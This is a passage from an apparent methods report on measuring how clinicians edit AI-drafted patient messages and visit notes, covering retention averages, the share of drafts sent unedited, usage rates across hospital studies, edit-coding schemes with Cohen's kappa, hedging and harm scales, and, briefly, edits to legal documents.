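There are also two ways to average retention over many notes. One is to divide the total number of words kept by the total number drafted, which gives longer notes more weight. The other is to calculate a percentage for each note and average the percentages, so that every note counts equally. Kang and Zhang use the first method because they want long, complex notes to contribute in proportion to the work they involve.

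Suppose a clinic produces one 1,000-word draft, of which the clinician keeps 990 words, and ten 100-word drafts, of which the clinician keeps 50 words each. Weighted by length, retention is 1,490 of 2,000 words, or 74.5%. Averaged over the 11 documents, it is 54.5%. In general:

length-weighted average = document average + (covariance of length and retention ÷ average length)

The covariance is positive when clinicians keep a larger proportion of long drafts than of short ones, and the length-weighted average is then higher than the document average. Templates make this likely. Rule and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of templated text was associated with a note about 1.6% longer, so longer notes tended to contain more text that clinicians had little reason to edit. If AI drafts follow the same pattern, weighting by length favors the vendor. The document average better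 reflects how much of a typical note is kept, but Knowtex has not published it.

Either average can also hide how the editing is spread across drafts. If a hospital's drafts were all 500 words long, retention would be 98% whether clinicians changed ten words in every draft or signed 49 out of 50 drafts unchanged and deleted the other.

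## The share of drafts sent without any edit

The *unedited share* is the proportion of drafts that reviewers send or sign without changes. It is 0% at a hospital where reviewers change a few words in every draft, and 98% at one where they leave 49 of every 50 drafts unchanged. Retention does not distinguish between these two hospitals.

The measure is easy to collect because a program only has to check whether each draft is identical to its final version. It doesn't have to align the two texts or divide by the length of either. Managers also understand the result without having a formula explained to them.

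The drawback is that every change counts the same. In the metoprolol example, Final A (dose corrected) and Final B (rewritten in shorthand, wrong dose left in) both count as edited. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study from Groningen in the Netherlands, includes a real draft that advised a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. The clinician rewrote nearly all of it and changed the wait to four weeks. That reply counts as edited, just as it would if the clinician had only added a comma.

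The share of drafts sent without any edit also doesn't show what kinds of changes reviewers made to the rest. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises work by Poursoltan and colleagues on which edits take up physicians' time. Messages about clinical interpretations took the most time each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall.

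### Four denominators

Suppose a clinic's system generates 1,000 drafts in a month. Clinicians see 600 of them, because front-desk staff deal with the other 400 messages. The clinicians send 500 replies. They type 300 in a blank box and start the other 200 from the draft. They send 80 of those 200 unchanged.

| Denominator | Calculation | Unedited share |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts generated | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |
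| Drafts shown to a clinician | 80 of 600 | 13% |
| Replies sent | 80 of 500 | 16% |
| Drafts the clinician started from | 80 of 200 | 40% |

A vendor could truthfully report 40% and a sceptical hospital 8%, depending on the denominator each uses. A hospital that pays for every draft, used or not, would naturally divide by the number of drafts generated. A patient would want to know how often a doctor's message is entirely the system's wording, and dividing by the number of replies sent comes closer to measuring that.

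If the share counts only the drafts that clinicians started from, it excludes the ones they rejected, so it can rise when clinicians become choosier. For example, if they send 80 of 200 such drafts unchanged one month and 70 of 100 the next, the share rises from 40% to 70%, although they sent ten fewer drafts unchanged.

Subtracting the share of drafts sent unedited from 100% doesn't always give the share that reviewers edited. When the unedited share is calculated from all drafts generated, the remaining 92% consists of 120 drafts that clinicians edited and 800 that they never used.

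### Cases that are hard to classify

Some record systems automatically add a greeting or signature. If the sent message includes that text but the saved draft doesn't, an exact comparison finds a change in every reply, and the unedited share is 0% even if nobody edited a draft. The hospital can fix this by saving the draft after the system adds the text. Ignoring greetings in the comparison is riskier, because a greeting can contain a serious error. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in drafts at Stanford, including the wrong patient name in the greeting.

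It is safer to call a draft "unedited" only when the sent text is identical, and to report nearly identical texts separately. Under this rule, a single changed comma makes a draft "edited", even if it was ready to send for most purposes. A small tolerance, such as DeepScribe allows when it calls a note minimally edited, would avoid this. But any tolerance wide enough to be useful would also count Final A as unedited, even though its dose correction changed 2.3% of the characters. Even a comma can matter, since "No chest pain" and "No, chest pain" are opposite answers to a doctor's question.

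A reviewer can also edit a draft without changing its medical content. For *When AI Writes Back*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 physicians at the University of California, Irvine, who were piloting AI-drafted replies. One psychiatrist removed the notice that AI had helped write the message when a patient had what the psychiatrist called "technology paranoia". The reply then counts as edited, although the answer to the patient's question is the same, and the patient no longer learns that AI was involved.

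A draft that a clinician reads and discards lowers the unedited share if the hospital counts all drafts shown, but has no effect if it counts only drafts that clinicians started from. Clinicians may discard a draft for reasons other than errors. One Stanford clinician received almost a whole letter about a refill that needed only "Yes, I will send!" It is also hard to know whether a clinician read an unused draft. Researchers in New York, quoted by TechTarget, could not be certain from their data, but they estimated that reading the draft more than doubled the time spent compared with reading the patient's message alone.

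The opposite problem arises when a clinician clicks "blank reply" and then copies the draft in by hand. The audit log records the draft as rejected, even though the patient receives its text. Comparing every reply with its draft catches these copies. The Groningen researchers did this with BLEU-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. The median for blank replies was 0.01, so copying whole drafts can't have been common there.

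### How often clinicians start from a draft

Most deployment studies measure whether clinicians start from the draft, not whether they send it unchanged. In an early example, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in July and August 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the drafts. A draft counted as used if the clinician clicked "start with draft", however much they then edited it.

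The widely quoted figure of 20% of drafts used is an average of each clinician's own rate, so a clinician who answered three messages counts as much as one who answered three hundred. Together, clinicians used about 1,400 of the 9,621 available drafts, or 14%. They used drafts in 11% of all 12,844 replies, a total that includes replies for which the system had no draft. The average and combined rates differed most among physicians and advanced practice providers in gastroenterology. Their individual rates averaged 24%, but together they used fewer than 9% of the drafts available to them.

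Later studies cover other health systems and longer periods. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs from a New York health system. The study covered more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) describes a pilot in 13 outpatient specialties that included support staff as well as clinicians. Chen and colleagues sampled messages from 11 specialties at Stanford a year after the first study there.

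| Deployment | Who or what the study covered | Drafts used | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, July–August 2023 | 162 clinicians | 20% averaged by clinician, 14% pooled | Replies with a draft available |
| 13-specialty pilot, August 2023–July 2024 | 323 clinicians and support staff | 38% (mean) | Unclear |
| New York, October 2023–August 2024 | 75 health professionals | 19.4% | Cases in which a draft was shown |
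| Groningen, March–June 2024 | 100 clinicians, 919 replies | 58% | Replies sent |
| Stanford, October 2024–January 2025 | 1,570 sampled messages | 8.4% | Messages with both a draft and a reply |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the products or the hospitals. The pilot's 38% is a "generated draft utilization rate", which could refer to drafts generated, drafts shown or replies sent. At Stanford, the later sample covered more specialties, and Chen and colleagues do not define what counted as using a draft, so the fall from 14% to 8.4% does not show that clinicians lost interest.

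The New York result depends heavily on which drafts are counted. The system there drafted an answer to every incoming message, including the 80% that never received a reply. NYU's Stern business school describes the 19.4% as a share of cases in which a draft was shown. If those were the messages that staff answered, as seems likely, they used about 4% of all the drafts generated. Switching off drafts for messages that need no answer would raise that 4% considerably, even if clinicians worked exactly as before. The hospital also revised its instructions to the model during the study, and use rose from 12% to 20%.

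Usage also depends on job and specialty. In the 13-specialty pilot, clinicians used drafts more than scheduling staff did (43% versus 33%). Clinical pharmacists in primary care at Stanford averaged 44%, compared with 11% for primary care nurses, though there were only eight pharmacists and four nurses. In Groningen, the proportion of replies that clinicians started from the draft ranged from 21% in oncology to 95% in neurology and 100% in orthopaedics. A hospital's overall rate could therefore change a lot when it extends drafting to another department, even if draft quality stays the same.

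Groningen's 58% is well above the American figures, but it may include drafts that clinicians clicked on by mistake and then deleted. The researchers suspected this, so they looked for replies that scored below 0.1 on BLEU-1, a measure of shared words. They found 302 among the 529 replies that began as drafts. The other 227 make up 25% of all replies, which is much closer to the American figures. The true proportion may be higher, because the median score on ROUGE-1, another measure of shared words, was 0.58 for the 302 supposedly abandoned drafts and 0.16 for replies started from blank. At least some of those clinicians probably kept a fair amount of the draft.

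*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) calls draft use "a poor indicator of meaningful impact" on doctors' burden or patients' care. Lee's hospital at Ohio State University tested drafts with six primary care physicians. Two dropped out early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool, partly because reviewing and editing the drafts took extra mental effort. If the physicians had kept clicking on the drafts, a usage rate would not have shown that complaint.

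In other studies, clinicians judge drafts they will not send. Lee and a second physician rated whether they would use each of 201 drafts, but "minor to no edits" was a single category, so even a full set of ratings could not show what share they would have sent unedited. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians thought that drafts from two models run by their own institution would need less editing than Epic's drafts. They were judging drafts for 51 selected messages, and a busy clinician might treat the same drafts differently in practice.

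### How many drafts go out unchanged

The share of drafts sent unedited cannot be larger than the share used. At Stanford in 2023, clinicians started from 14% of the available drafts, so they sent at most 14% unchanged, apart from any they copied by hand. Garcia and colleagues do not report how many of the used drafts clinicians sent unchanged.

The Groningen scores allow a tighter estimate. An unchanged draft has a BLEU-1 score of 1. Among the 227 replies that kept a meaningful amount of the draft, the median score was 0.51 and the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles) was 0.41, so the upper quartile was at most 0.51 + 0.41 = 0.92. At least three quarters of these replies therefore scored 0.92 or lower, and at most about 57 could have been sent unchanged. That is 6% of all replies, or 11% of those that clinicians started from a draft.

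This ceiling would be too low if the record system automatically added signatures or greetings, because they would bring an unedited draft's score below 1. Still, the ceiling is consistent with earlier evidence. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them.

Taylor and colleagues report that physicians in the Davis pilot left 143 of 960 visit notes (14.9%) completely unedited. The 960 notes are those for which the vendor could supply an editing figure, so the percentage shouldn't be compared with a share of all the replies a clinic sends. The share also depends on which review step is measured. If a junior doctor rewrites a discharge summary and a senior doctor signs it unchanged, the summary is edited at the first step and unedited at the second.

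### Efficiency or inattention

People who want to save clinicians time see a high unedited share as good news, since the best draft for that purpose is one that needs no edits. Timothy Burdick, who works on drafted replies at Dartmouth, says in the university's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that small edits are easier than writing from scratch. He guesses that the drafts bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. The unedited share is a poor test of that threshold, because a clinic whose physicians change 5% of every draft would meet it with an unedited share of 0%.

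A high share of unedited drafts can also mean that reviewers aren't reading them. A physician told Hu and colleagues that overworked medical assistants "may just point and click", sending patients inappropriate messages. Another said that a physician who doesn't thoroughly vet a message before sending it creates "a huge ethical problem". Most of the 21 physicians had no ethical objection to drafted replies as long as a physician reviewed them, but the unedited share doesn't measure whether that review took place.

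In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) call drafts that need heavy editing unreliable because they add to the workload, and use "irresponsibility" for sending poor draft text unedited. In their offline tests, three small language models without special instructions or training reproduced less than a third of the content of replies written by expert clinicians. If deployed drafts are similar, a clinician who sends one unchanged is usually accepting something quite different from what they would have written. That need not be careless, because there are often several good ways to answer a patient. The share of drafts sent unchanged also depends on the kind of message, since a clinic that mostly confirms refills could read every draft and still send many without edits.

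Chen and colleagues found some evidence that clinicians pay attention when deciding whether to use a draft. A language model checked the 1,570 drafts and flagged 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used, compared with 0.69 among those they discarded. Wrong names and incomplete answers were less common in the used drafts, while a few subtler omissions, such as failing to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common. The evidence for these increases is weak, because the largest was 1.1 percentage points, or at most one or two of the 132 used drafts, and the model's error labels exactly matched a physician's in only half of the 100 messages the physician checked. The model also checked the drafts before any editing, so the comparison doesn't show whether clinicians corrected the remaining errors before sending.

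The Groningen study does not establish that clinicians used the drafts safely, although the researchers conclude this from the 58% usage rate and the varying amounts of editing. Clinicians had to open a draft as a reply before sending it, but they could do so without reading it, and the study did not count errors in the drafts or the sent messages. To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, researchers need drafts whose errors they already know. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation of this kind, in which four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

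## Human coding of edits as clinically significant or stylistic

A person reading the edits can tell the corrected dose in Final A from the abbreviations in Final B, which none of the counts described so far can do. In *coding*, researchers give each edit a label from a fixed list and then count the labels. The work is slow, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers treat as one edit and which labels they allow.

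### Building a coding study

A program first pairs each passage of the draft with the passage that replaced it. When a clinician has rewritten a whole paragraph, someone has to decide whether a new sentence is a version of an old one or a separate addition. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, a June 2026 study of notes from University of California Health, uses a similarity score out of 100. Two sentences that score 75 or more count as a pair, and a pair that scores 97 or more counts as unchanged. The 97 cut-off can hide a correction. If the score is the percentage of characters that match, changing 25 to 50 in a 100-character sentence gives 98, and the program records no edit.

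The researchers then choose the *edit unit*, the stretch of changed text they code as one edit. Suppose a clinician corrects the metoprolol dose and also rewrites the note in shorthand: "Pt denies chest pain. Start metoprolol 50 mg BID. RTC in 2 weeks." The dose change is the only correction, and the share of edits it accounts for depends on the edit unit.

| Edit unit | Edits in the note | Share containing the correction |
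|---|---|---|
| Unbroken run of changed words | 4 | 25% |
| Sentence | 3 | 33% |
| Reason for the change | 2 | 50% |
| Whole note | 1 | 100% |

In their content analysis at Irvine, Guo and colleagues used as their coding unit the smallest group of whole sentences that contained a change and any changes adjoining it. This gives coders enough context to understand the edit, but a single unit may mix a correction with several abbreviations. Jeong and colleagues instead use the "atomic edit", the smallest change that comes from a single intention of the clinician. If a clinician puts several phrases into shorthand and also changes a dose, all the shorthand is one edit and the new dose is another. This is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but whoever divides up the edits has to guess the clinician's intentions.

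Researchers next write a codebook, which lists the labels with a definition and an example for each. They usually draft it from a small batch of edits and revise it until they stop finding new kinds of edits in further notes. Two researchers at Irvine reached that point after about 70 notes. The coders then work separately, because agreement between people who have already conferred is very weak evidence that the labels are reliable. Afterwards the team measures how often the coders agreed and settles the disagreements by discussion.

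### Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, two coders decide whether a label applies to each of 100 edit units, once for a common label and once for a rare one.

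| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply it | 30 | 3 |
| Only coder A applies it | 10 | 2 |
| Only coder B applies it | 10 | 2 |
| Neither applies it | 50 | 93 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Each coder applies the common label to 40 of the 100 units. If they did so at random, both would apply it to 16% of units (0.4 × 0.4) and both would withhold it from 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree on 52% by chance. They actually agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

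For the rare label, 96% agreement gives the same kappa. Most of that agreement comes from units to which neither coder gave the label. Seven units received the label from at least one coder, but only three received it from both. A study that reports 96% agreement on a rare kind of edit may therefore have coders who can't reliably recognise it.

### Surface changes and changes of meaning

The division between stylistic and substantive edits is older than AI drafting. Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte proposed an influential version in 1981 to study how students and experienced writers revise their own essays. Guislain (1988) reproduces their scheme in *Revision*, a master's report at Kansas State University, and calls it the most robust of its time.

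Faigley and Witte separated surface changes, which do not add or remove information, from text-base changes, which do. Surface changes include paraphrases that keep the meaning and corrections of form, such as spelling, punctuation and abbreviations. Text-base changes are either microstructure changes, which leave the gist unchanged, or macrostructure changes, which alter it.

Under Faigley and Witte's scheme, "BID" in the metoprolol note is a surface change and the new dose is a text-base change, which is the distinction a hospital would want. But the new dose is only a microstructure change, because the gist of the note is still that the patient starts metoprolol and returns in two weeks. Faigley and Witte ranked changes by their effect on an essay, and in a medical note a small detail can matter more than the gist.

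Early research in the same tradition found that heavy revision does not guarantee quality. Lillian Bridwell asked 100 final-year school students to write an essay and then revise it in another class. According to Guislain, ratings of the most heavily revised essays ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom, and one of the least revised essays was rated highly.

### What clinicians at Irvine edited

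Most of what is known about the content of edits to AI-drafted notes comes from a content analysis by Guo and colleagues, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in May 2026. They sampled 200 notes, each with at least one edited AI section. They took two notes from each specialty where available, so rare specialties have more weight in the sample than in the hospital's daily work. The diff program found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which formed 713 edit units. Eight coders labelled the units with 11 codes and could give a unit more than one.

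| Code | Edit units | Share of 713 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 285 | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 216 | 30.3% | "Cramping" to "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 195 | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" |
| Diagnosis | 185 | 25.9% | "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 135 | 18.9% | Earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
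| Social context | 127 | 17.8% | "lives with spouse" added |
| Name and demographics | 63 | 8.8% | Misspelled name corrected |
| Lay or clinical wording | 51 | 7.2% | "pain" to "myalgia" |
| Abbreviation | 32 | 4.5% | "right arm" to "R arm" |
| Certainty or hedging | 29 | 4.1% | "due to" to "likely due to" |
| Empathy and politeness | 22 | 3.1% | "It was a pleasure to see" the patient added |

An EEG is a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The first seven codes cover clinical content, the next two cover terminology, and the last two cover language and style.

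A clinical code identifies only the subject of the clinician's edit, so the table is not a list of the software's mistakes. Of the seven examples of clinical content, only the Keppra dose and the misspelled name are clearly errors in the draft. "Cramping at night" adds detail to something that was already true. The software may have left out a spouse whom the patient mentioned, or the clinician may have known about the spouse for years. Guo and colleagues verified neither version of the text, so the 40.0% for test orders is not an error rate.

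Some edits with a clinical code don't change the meaning. When clinicians standardised drug names, for instance, Guo and colleagues counted this as editing medication. One clinician replaced "Lexapro" with "escitalopram", the generic name for the same antidepressant. That edit is stylistic by this report's definitions.

The codebook also has no label for moving, condensing or reformatting text, although Guo and colleagues describe this as one of the five main patterns they found. If a clinician turns a paragraph about medication into a bulleted list, a coder can only label the edit as medication or leave it unlabelled. This probably makes the edits look more clinical than they were. Only 134 of the 1,340 labels across the 11 codes are for terminology or style, so at most 19% of the units can have a stylistic label under this codebook.

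The size of the edit unit also raises the percentages. Each unit received 1.9 labels on average. If the researchers had counted each run of changed words as a separate edit, each edit would have covered fewer subjects, and the share for orders would probably have been lower than 40.0%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that making the software more factually reliable should be a top priority. Wrong names and doses are a good reason to want that, but the counts do not establish how common these errors are. The counts better support the more modest recommendation that clinicians should routinely check names, drugs, doses and test details, because these are what their colleagues change.

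The coders' overall agreement on the labels, measured by kappa, was 0.568 after a training phase and two rounds of coding with discussion. The researchers calculated kappa on each of the 11 codes for each of the 28 pairs of coders, then averaged the results, so hedging, with 29 units, counts as much as orders, with 285. The article doesn't report a separate kappa for each code, so readers can't tell whether the coders agreed well on medication and poorly on hedging, or the reverse.

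Guo and colleagues call 0.568 moderate, the label Richard Landis and Gary Koch gave in 1977 to values between 0.41 and 0.60. Mary McHugh, whose 2012 article on kappa Guo and colleagues cite for the method, calls values from 0.40 to 0.59 weak. The team settled its disagreements before counting, so the published labels are probably better than one coder's would be. The coders, seven PhD students and one MD-PhD student, had experience in health informatics, but a practising neurologist might have read some of the neurology edits differently.

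### Hedging

Adding "likely" to a sentence changes little text, and it is hard to say whether it changes the meaning. Guo and colleagues classified the change from "due to" to "likely due to" as language and style, a category that also includes politeness. Faigley and Witte had similarly listed modality (the grammar of "may" and "must") as a surface change, along with spelling and punctuation.

Some of the edits to certainty at Irvine clearly changed more than style. In one draft, the software stated that the patient had dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, and the clinician changed this to a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood test. Guo and colleagues describe this edit under their theme of certainty, but it replaces one diagnosis with another.

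Guo and colleagues' interviews with 30 clinicians suggest several reasons for hedging. One clinician said that doctors write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as "medico-legal protection in case it turns out differently." Another had said "possibly" during the visit, but the software wrote the diagnosis as definite. A third said the software records a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician explains aloud that the tests are meant to confirm it.

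The added hedge could be worded identically in all three cases. Restoring a "possibly" that the software dropped is a correction, and a recording of the visit would prove it. Hedging the unconfirmed diagnosis is also a correction, since the draft overstates what anyone knew, but the recording might contain no hedge. The lupus edit is harder to classify. It makes the note a less accurate record of what the clinician thought if the clinician was certain, but if a small doubt remained, it makes the note more accurate and also protects the clinician.

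The interviews can't show how common each reason is. The researchers showed clinicians prepared examples of five kinds of edit, including changes in certainty, and asked about the reasons for them. This prompted clinicians to discuss hedging even if they might never have raised it themselves, and often to explain edits they hadn't made. The 30 clinicians interviewed were also volunteers from the 99 contacted, and all used the same product, made by Abridge.

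The best evidence on frequency is *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, which compares 62,811 drafted sections with their final versions. A program searched for 536 words and phrases. Three reviewers had marked 386 of them as making a statement less certain, 46 as making it more certain and 104 as neutral. The reviewers' agreement was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two raters.

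Clinicians changed a hedging term within a replaced passage in 6,568 sections. The text became less certain in 52% of these, more certain in 38%, and neither in 9%. The difference is statistically significant, but in urology and endocrinology the average shift was towards more certainty. Some clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they would have less to correct if the software hedged by default. These figures suggest that hedging by default would also create new work, because clinicians would have to remove more hedges.

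The word list makes even this result uncertain because it includes "or" and "if". These words can express doubt, but they also have other uses, as in the instruction "return if the pain gets worse". One or both appear in eight of the ten most common swaps in the study, such as "or" to "if" and "may" to "or". The change from "likely" to "possibly", the clearest case of hedging, was the most common swap but occurred only 71 times.

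The comparison also leaves out most edits because it covers only sentences similar enough to form a pair, which make up 12% of the sentences that clinicians deleted, replaced or inserted. Clinicians added about 10,400 hedging terms within replaced passages and about 78,000 in entirely new text. The new text has no counterpart in the draft, so nobody can tell whether it was more or less certain.

### Three separate questions about an edit

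Hedging is hard to code when a codebook has one clinical and one stylistic category, because coders must choose between them. Jeong and colleagues instead ask three separate questions about each edit. They devised the scheme to choose which edits a model should learn from, but it is also useful for measurement.

- Is the edit *clinical* or *non-clinical*? A clinical edit changes the medical content. It corrects an error, adds something missing, removes something unnecessary, makes a statement more specific, or changes how certain it is. A non-clinical edit changes only layout, organisation or style.
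- Is a clinical edit *grounded* or *ungrounded*? It is grounded if the material the model had to work from supports the change.
- Is the edit *global* or *personal*? Most clinicians would make a global edit if they had the same draft and the same records, while a personal edit reflects one clinician's preference.

Under this scheme, "likely due to" is clinical because it changes the certainty of a diagnosis. It can also be personal, since Jeong and colleagues say that a change in confidence may reflect a clinician's own style. But their instructions to expert annotators give hedging as an example of using different language for "the same clinical content". An annotator who took this literally would mark the edit non-clinical.

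The experts were nurse practitioners with experience of hospital care. Three of them judged each of 25 edits. All three agreed on whether the edit was clinical in 84% of cases, and on whether it was global or personal in 64%. Three people guessing between two labels would all agree a quarter of the time, so chance could account for some of the agreement. Jeong and colleagues simulated the edits by having a language model alter drafts of discharge summaries to resemble what doctors had written, so the experts never had to interpret a real colleague's hurried change.

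Whether an edit is grounded matters most for judging the software. But there is only weak evidence for the estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit. Jeong and colleagues used an automated tagger, which flagged 57% of the notes. One author then checked a random 20 notes and judged the tagger right in 80% of cases. Multiplying 57% by 80% gives the estimate of 45.6%.

Only 20 notes were checked, so the tagger's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would put the share of ungrounded edits between about 32% and 54%. The calculation also assumes that the tagger missed nothing in the notes it didn't flag. Five of the six authors are affiliated with Abridge, which sells drafts and would benefit from a finding that many edits are ungrounded. Even at 32%, ungrounded edits would be too common to count every clinical edit as a mistake by the software.

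### Rating how much an edit matters

Neither codebook measures severity. Guo and colleagues count a corrected Keppra dose and a switch to a drug's generic name as one medication edit each, and Jeong and colleagues would count a wrong dose and a wrong date as one factual correction each. Coders need a scale of harm to identify the edits that protected a patient. Hospitals already use several such scales for other purposes.

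| Scale | What people rate | Levels | What they check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP index for medication errors | Harm that an error caused | A to I, where I is death | Reports of the incident |
| Davis survey of AI-drafted notes | Harm that an error in a draft could cause | 0 to 5 | The physician's own memory of the visit |
| RADPEER, for radiologists | How excusable a missed or wrong finding was, and whether it matters clinically | 1 to 3, with "a" or "b" added | The scan |
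| Chest X-ray error counts (Yu and colleagues, 2023) | Number of errors of six kinds | Significant or insignificant | An earlier radiologist's report |

The medication index is the most familiar scale in American hospitals, but it is the least suitable for coding edits because it puts errors that did not reach the patient in a single category, Category B. Any wrong dose that a reviewer corrects before signing belongs there, whether it would have caused a headache or a death. Coders therefore have to rate potential harm, as Taylor and colleagues asked the Davis physicians to do.

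Potential harm depends on the patient as well as the edit. Starting metoprolol at 25 mg instead of 50 mg may make little difference to someone with mildly raised blood pressure and a follow-up visit in two weeks. It could matter much more to someone who needs the drug to control a dangerously fast heartbeat. A coder who sees only the changed sentence can't tell these patients apart. Legal documents need a different scale because the harm is to someone's rights or money.

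Radiologists have the longest experience with this kind of rating. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review system, a second radiologist looks at the scan and scores the first one's report. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means missing a finding that a radiologist should usually catch. The second radiologist adds "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically and "b" if it is likely to.

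Coding the severity of an error separately from how obvious it is would be useful for AI drafts. A reviewer who corrects a 500 mg dose of metoprolol has prevented serious harm, but the error is so obvious that catching it is weak evidence of close reading. Correcting 25 mg to 50 mg is better evidence, even if the error was likely to cause little harm.

In the chest X-ray study by Feiyang Yu and colleagues, six radiologists counted errors such as missed findings, false findings and wrong locations by comparing each report with an earlier radiologist's report, not with the X-ray. If the earlier report was wrong, a correct one would seem to contain an error. The same problem arises in coding edits when coders treat the signed note as the truth, because the clinician may have been wrong.

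### What coders need to identify a correction

Coders need the recording of the visit before they can decide whether changing 25 mg to 50 mg corrected the draft. A transcript isn't enough, because if the software transcribed the dose incorrectly, a coder relying on the transcript would call the edit ungrounded. For discharge summaries, coders need all the records that the system had access to. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their public dataset may lack some of the original notes, which would make some edits look ungrounded when they weren't.

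Coders can't tell from the recording why a reviewer made an ungrounded edit, so they need the reviewer's reason, preferably from the same day. A hospital could ask about one edit in fifty when the clinician signs, offering a short list of answers such as "the draft was wrong", "new information" and "my preference". Clinicians may well choose "the draft was wrong" too often because it sounds better than "my preference", so somebody should check a sample of the answers against the recordings.

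The last requirement is for someone who can see the patient's chart to rate the potential harm. None of the studies described here met all three requirements. A hospital that met them could report how many edits corrected an error in the draft and how many of those errors were dangerous.

Collecting this evidence would take a lot of expert time. The nurse practitioners who tested Jeong and colleagues' scheme spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each, partly because they had to read the surrounding documents. At that rate, having three experts judge the 713 edit units from Irvine would take about 640 hours. Hospitals could do this for a small sample once or twice a year but not for every note, so researchers are trying to have language models do the coding.

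Coders label only the text that reviewers changed, so even if every label were correct, they would miss the wrong dose in Final B and Final C.

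## Edits to legal and police documents

A change to a legal document is significant if it alters somebody's rights or duties, a fact that a court may rely on, or who bears a risk. Clinical codebooks are of little use here because they group edits by medical subject. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American case law that judges often cite, defines an alteration to a written contract as material if it would change the parties' legal relations.

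Length plays no part in that test. In these invented examples, the longest edit is the only one with no legal effect.

| Edit | Character edit distance | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplier may insure the goods" to "shall insure" | 4 | A choice becomes a duty |
| Liability limit of "$100,000" to "$1,000,000" | 2 | The supplier's largest possible loss rises tenfold |
| "The suspect was now armed" to "was not armed" | 1 | A fact in evidence is reversed |
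| "In the event that the goods are late" to "If the goods are late" | 16 | None |

Changing "may" to "shall" in a contract normally turns a supplier's option into an obligation. Courts have occasionally read "shall" as optional, so someone coding the edit needs to know the governing law as well as the ordinary meaning of the words.

In 2017, the federal appeals court in Boston decided *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, a dispute over a missing comma. Maine's overtime law exempted a list of activities involving perishable food, such as canning and freezing, that ended with "packing for shipment or distribution". The dairy's drivers delivered food but did not pack it. The dairy argued that "distribution" was a separate item, so the drivers had no right to overtime. The drivers argued that the last item was packing, whether for shipment or for distribution. A comma after "shipment" would have settled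 the matter in the dairy's favour.

Maine's manual for drafting laws had a rule against putting a comma before the last item in a list, which helped the dairy. The drivers pointed out that the other activities all ended in "-ing" and "distribution" did not. The judges found the wording ambiguous and ruled for the drivers, because Maine's courts read wage laws broadly to protect workers. The dairy later settled for $5 million, and the legislature rewrote the list with semicolons.

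Adding that comma is a one-character edit, and a human coder could easily miss its importance because the same comma would change nothing in most other lists.

### Redlines and tracked changes

Lawyers were recording edits long before AI drafting. A *redline* is a copy of a document that shows deleted text struck through and new text underlined. Lawyers can make one with Microsoft Word's Track Changes, which records each insertion and deletion as someone types it, with a name and a time. They can also use a program that compares two saved files, like a programmer's diff, and so also finds changes made with tracking switched off.

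Track Changes and document comparison can give different counts. If a lawyer deletes the word "thirty" and then types it again, Track Changes records a deletion and an insertion, while a comparison shows no change. The names in tracked changes also help separate a lawyer's own edits from the other side's.

If a lawyer pastes an AI draft into Word with tracking on, Word marks the whole draft as the lawyer's insertion. When the same lawyer deletes part of it, that part disappears, because Word does not keep text that one person added and then removed. To measure the lawyer's edits, a firm therefore has to save the original draft as a separate file. Lawyers also often accept all the changes and remove the editing history before sending a document, so that the other side can't see their thinking.

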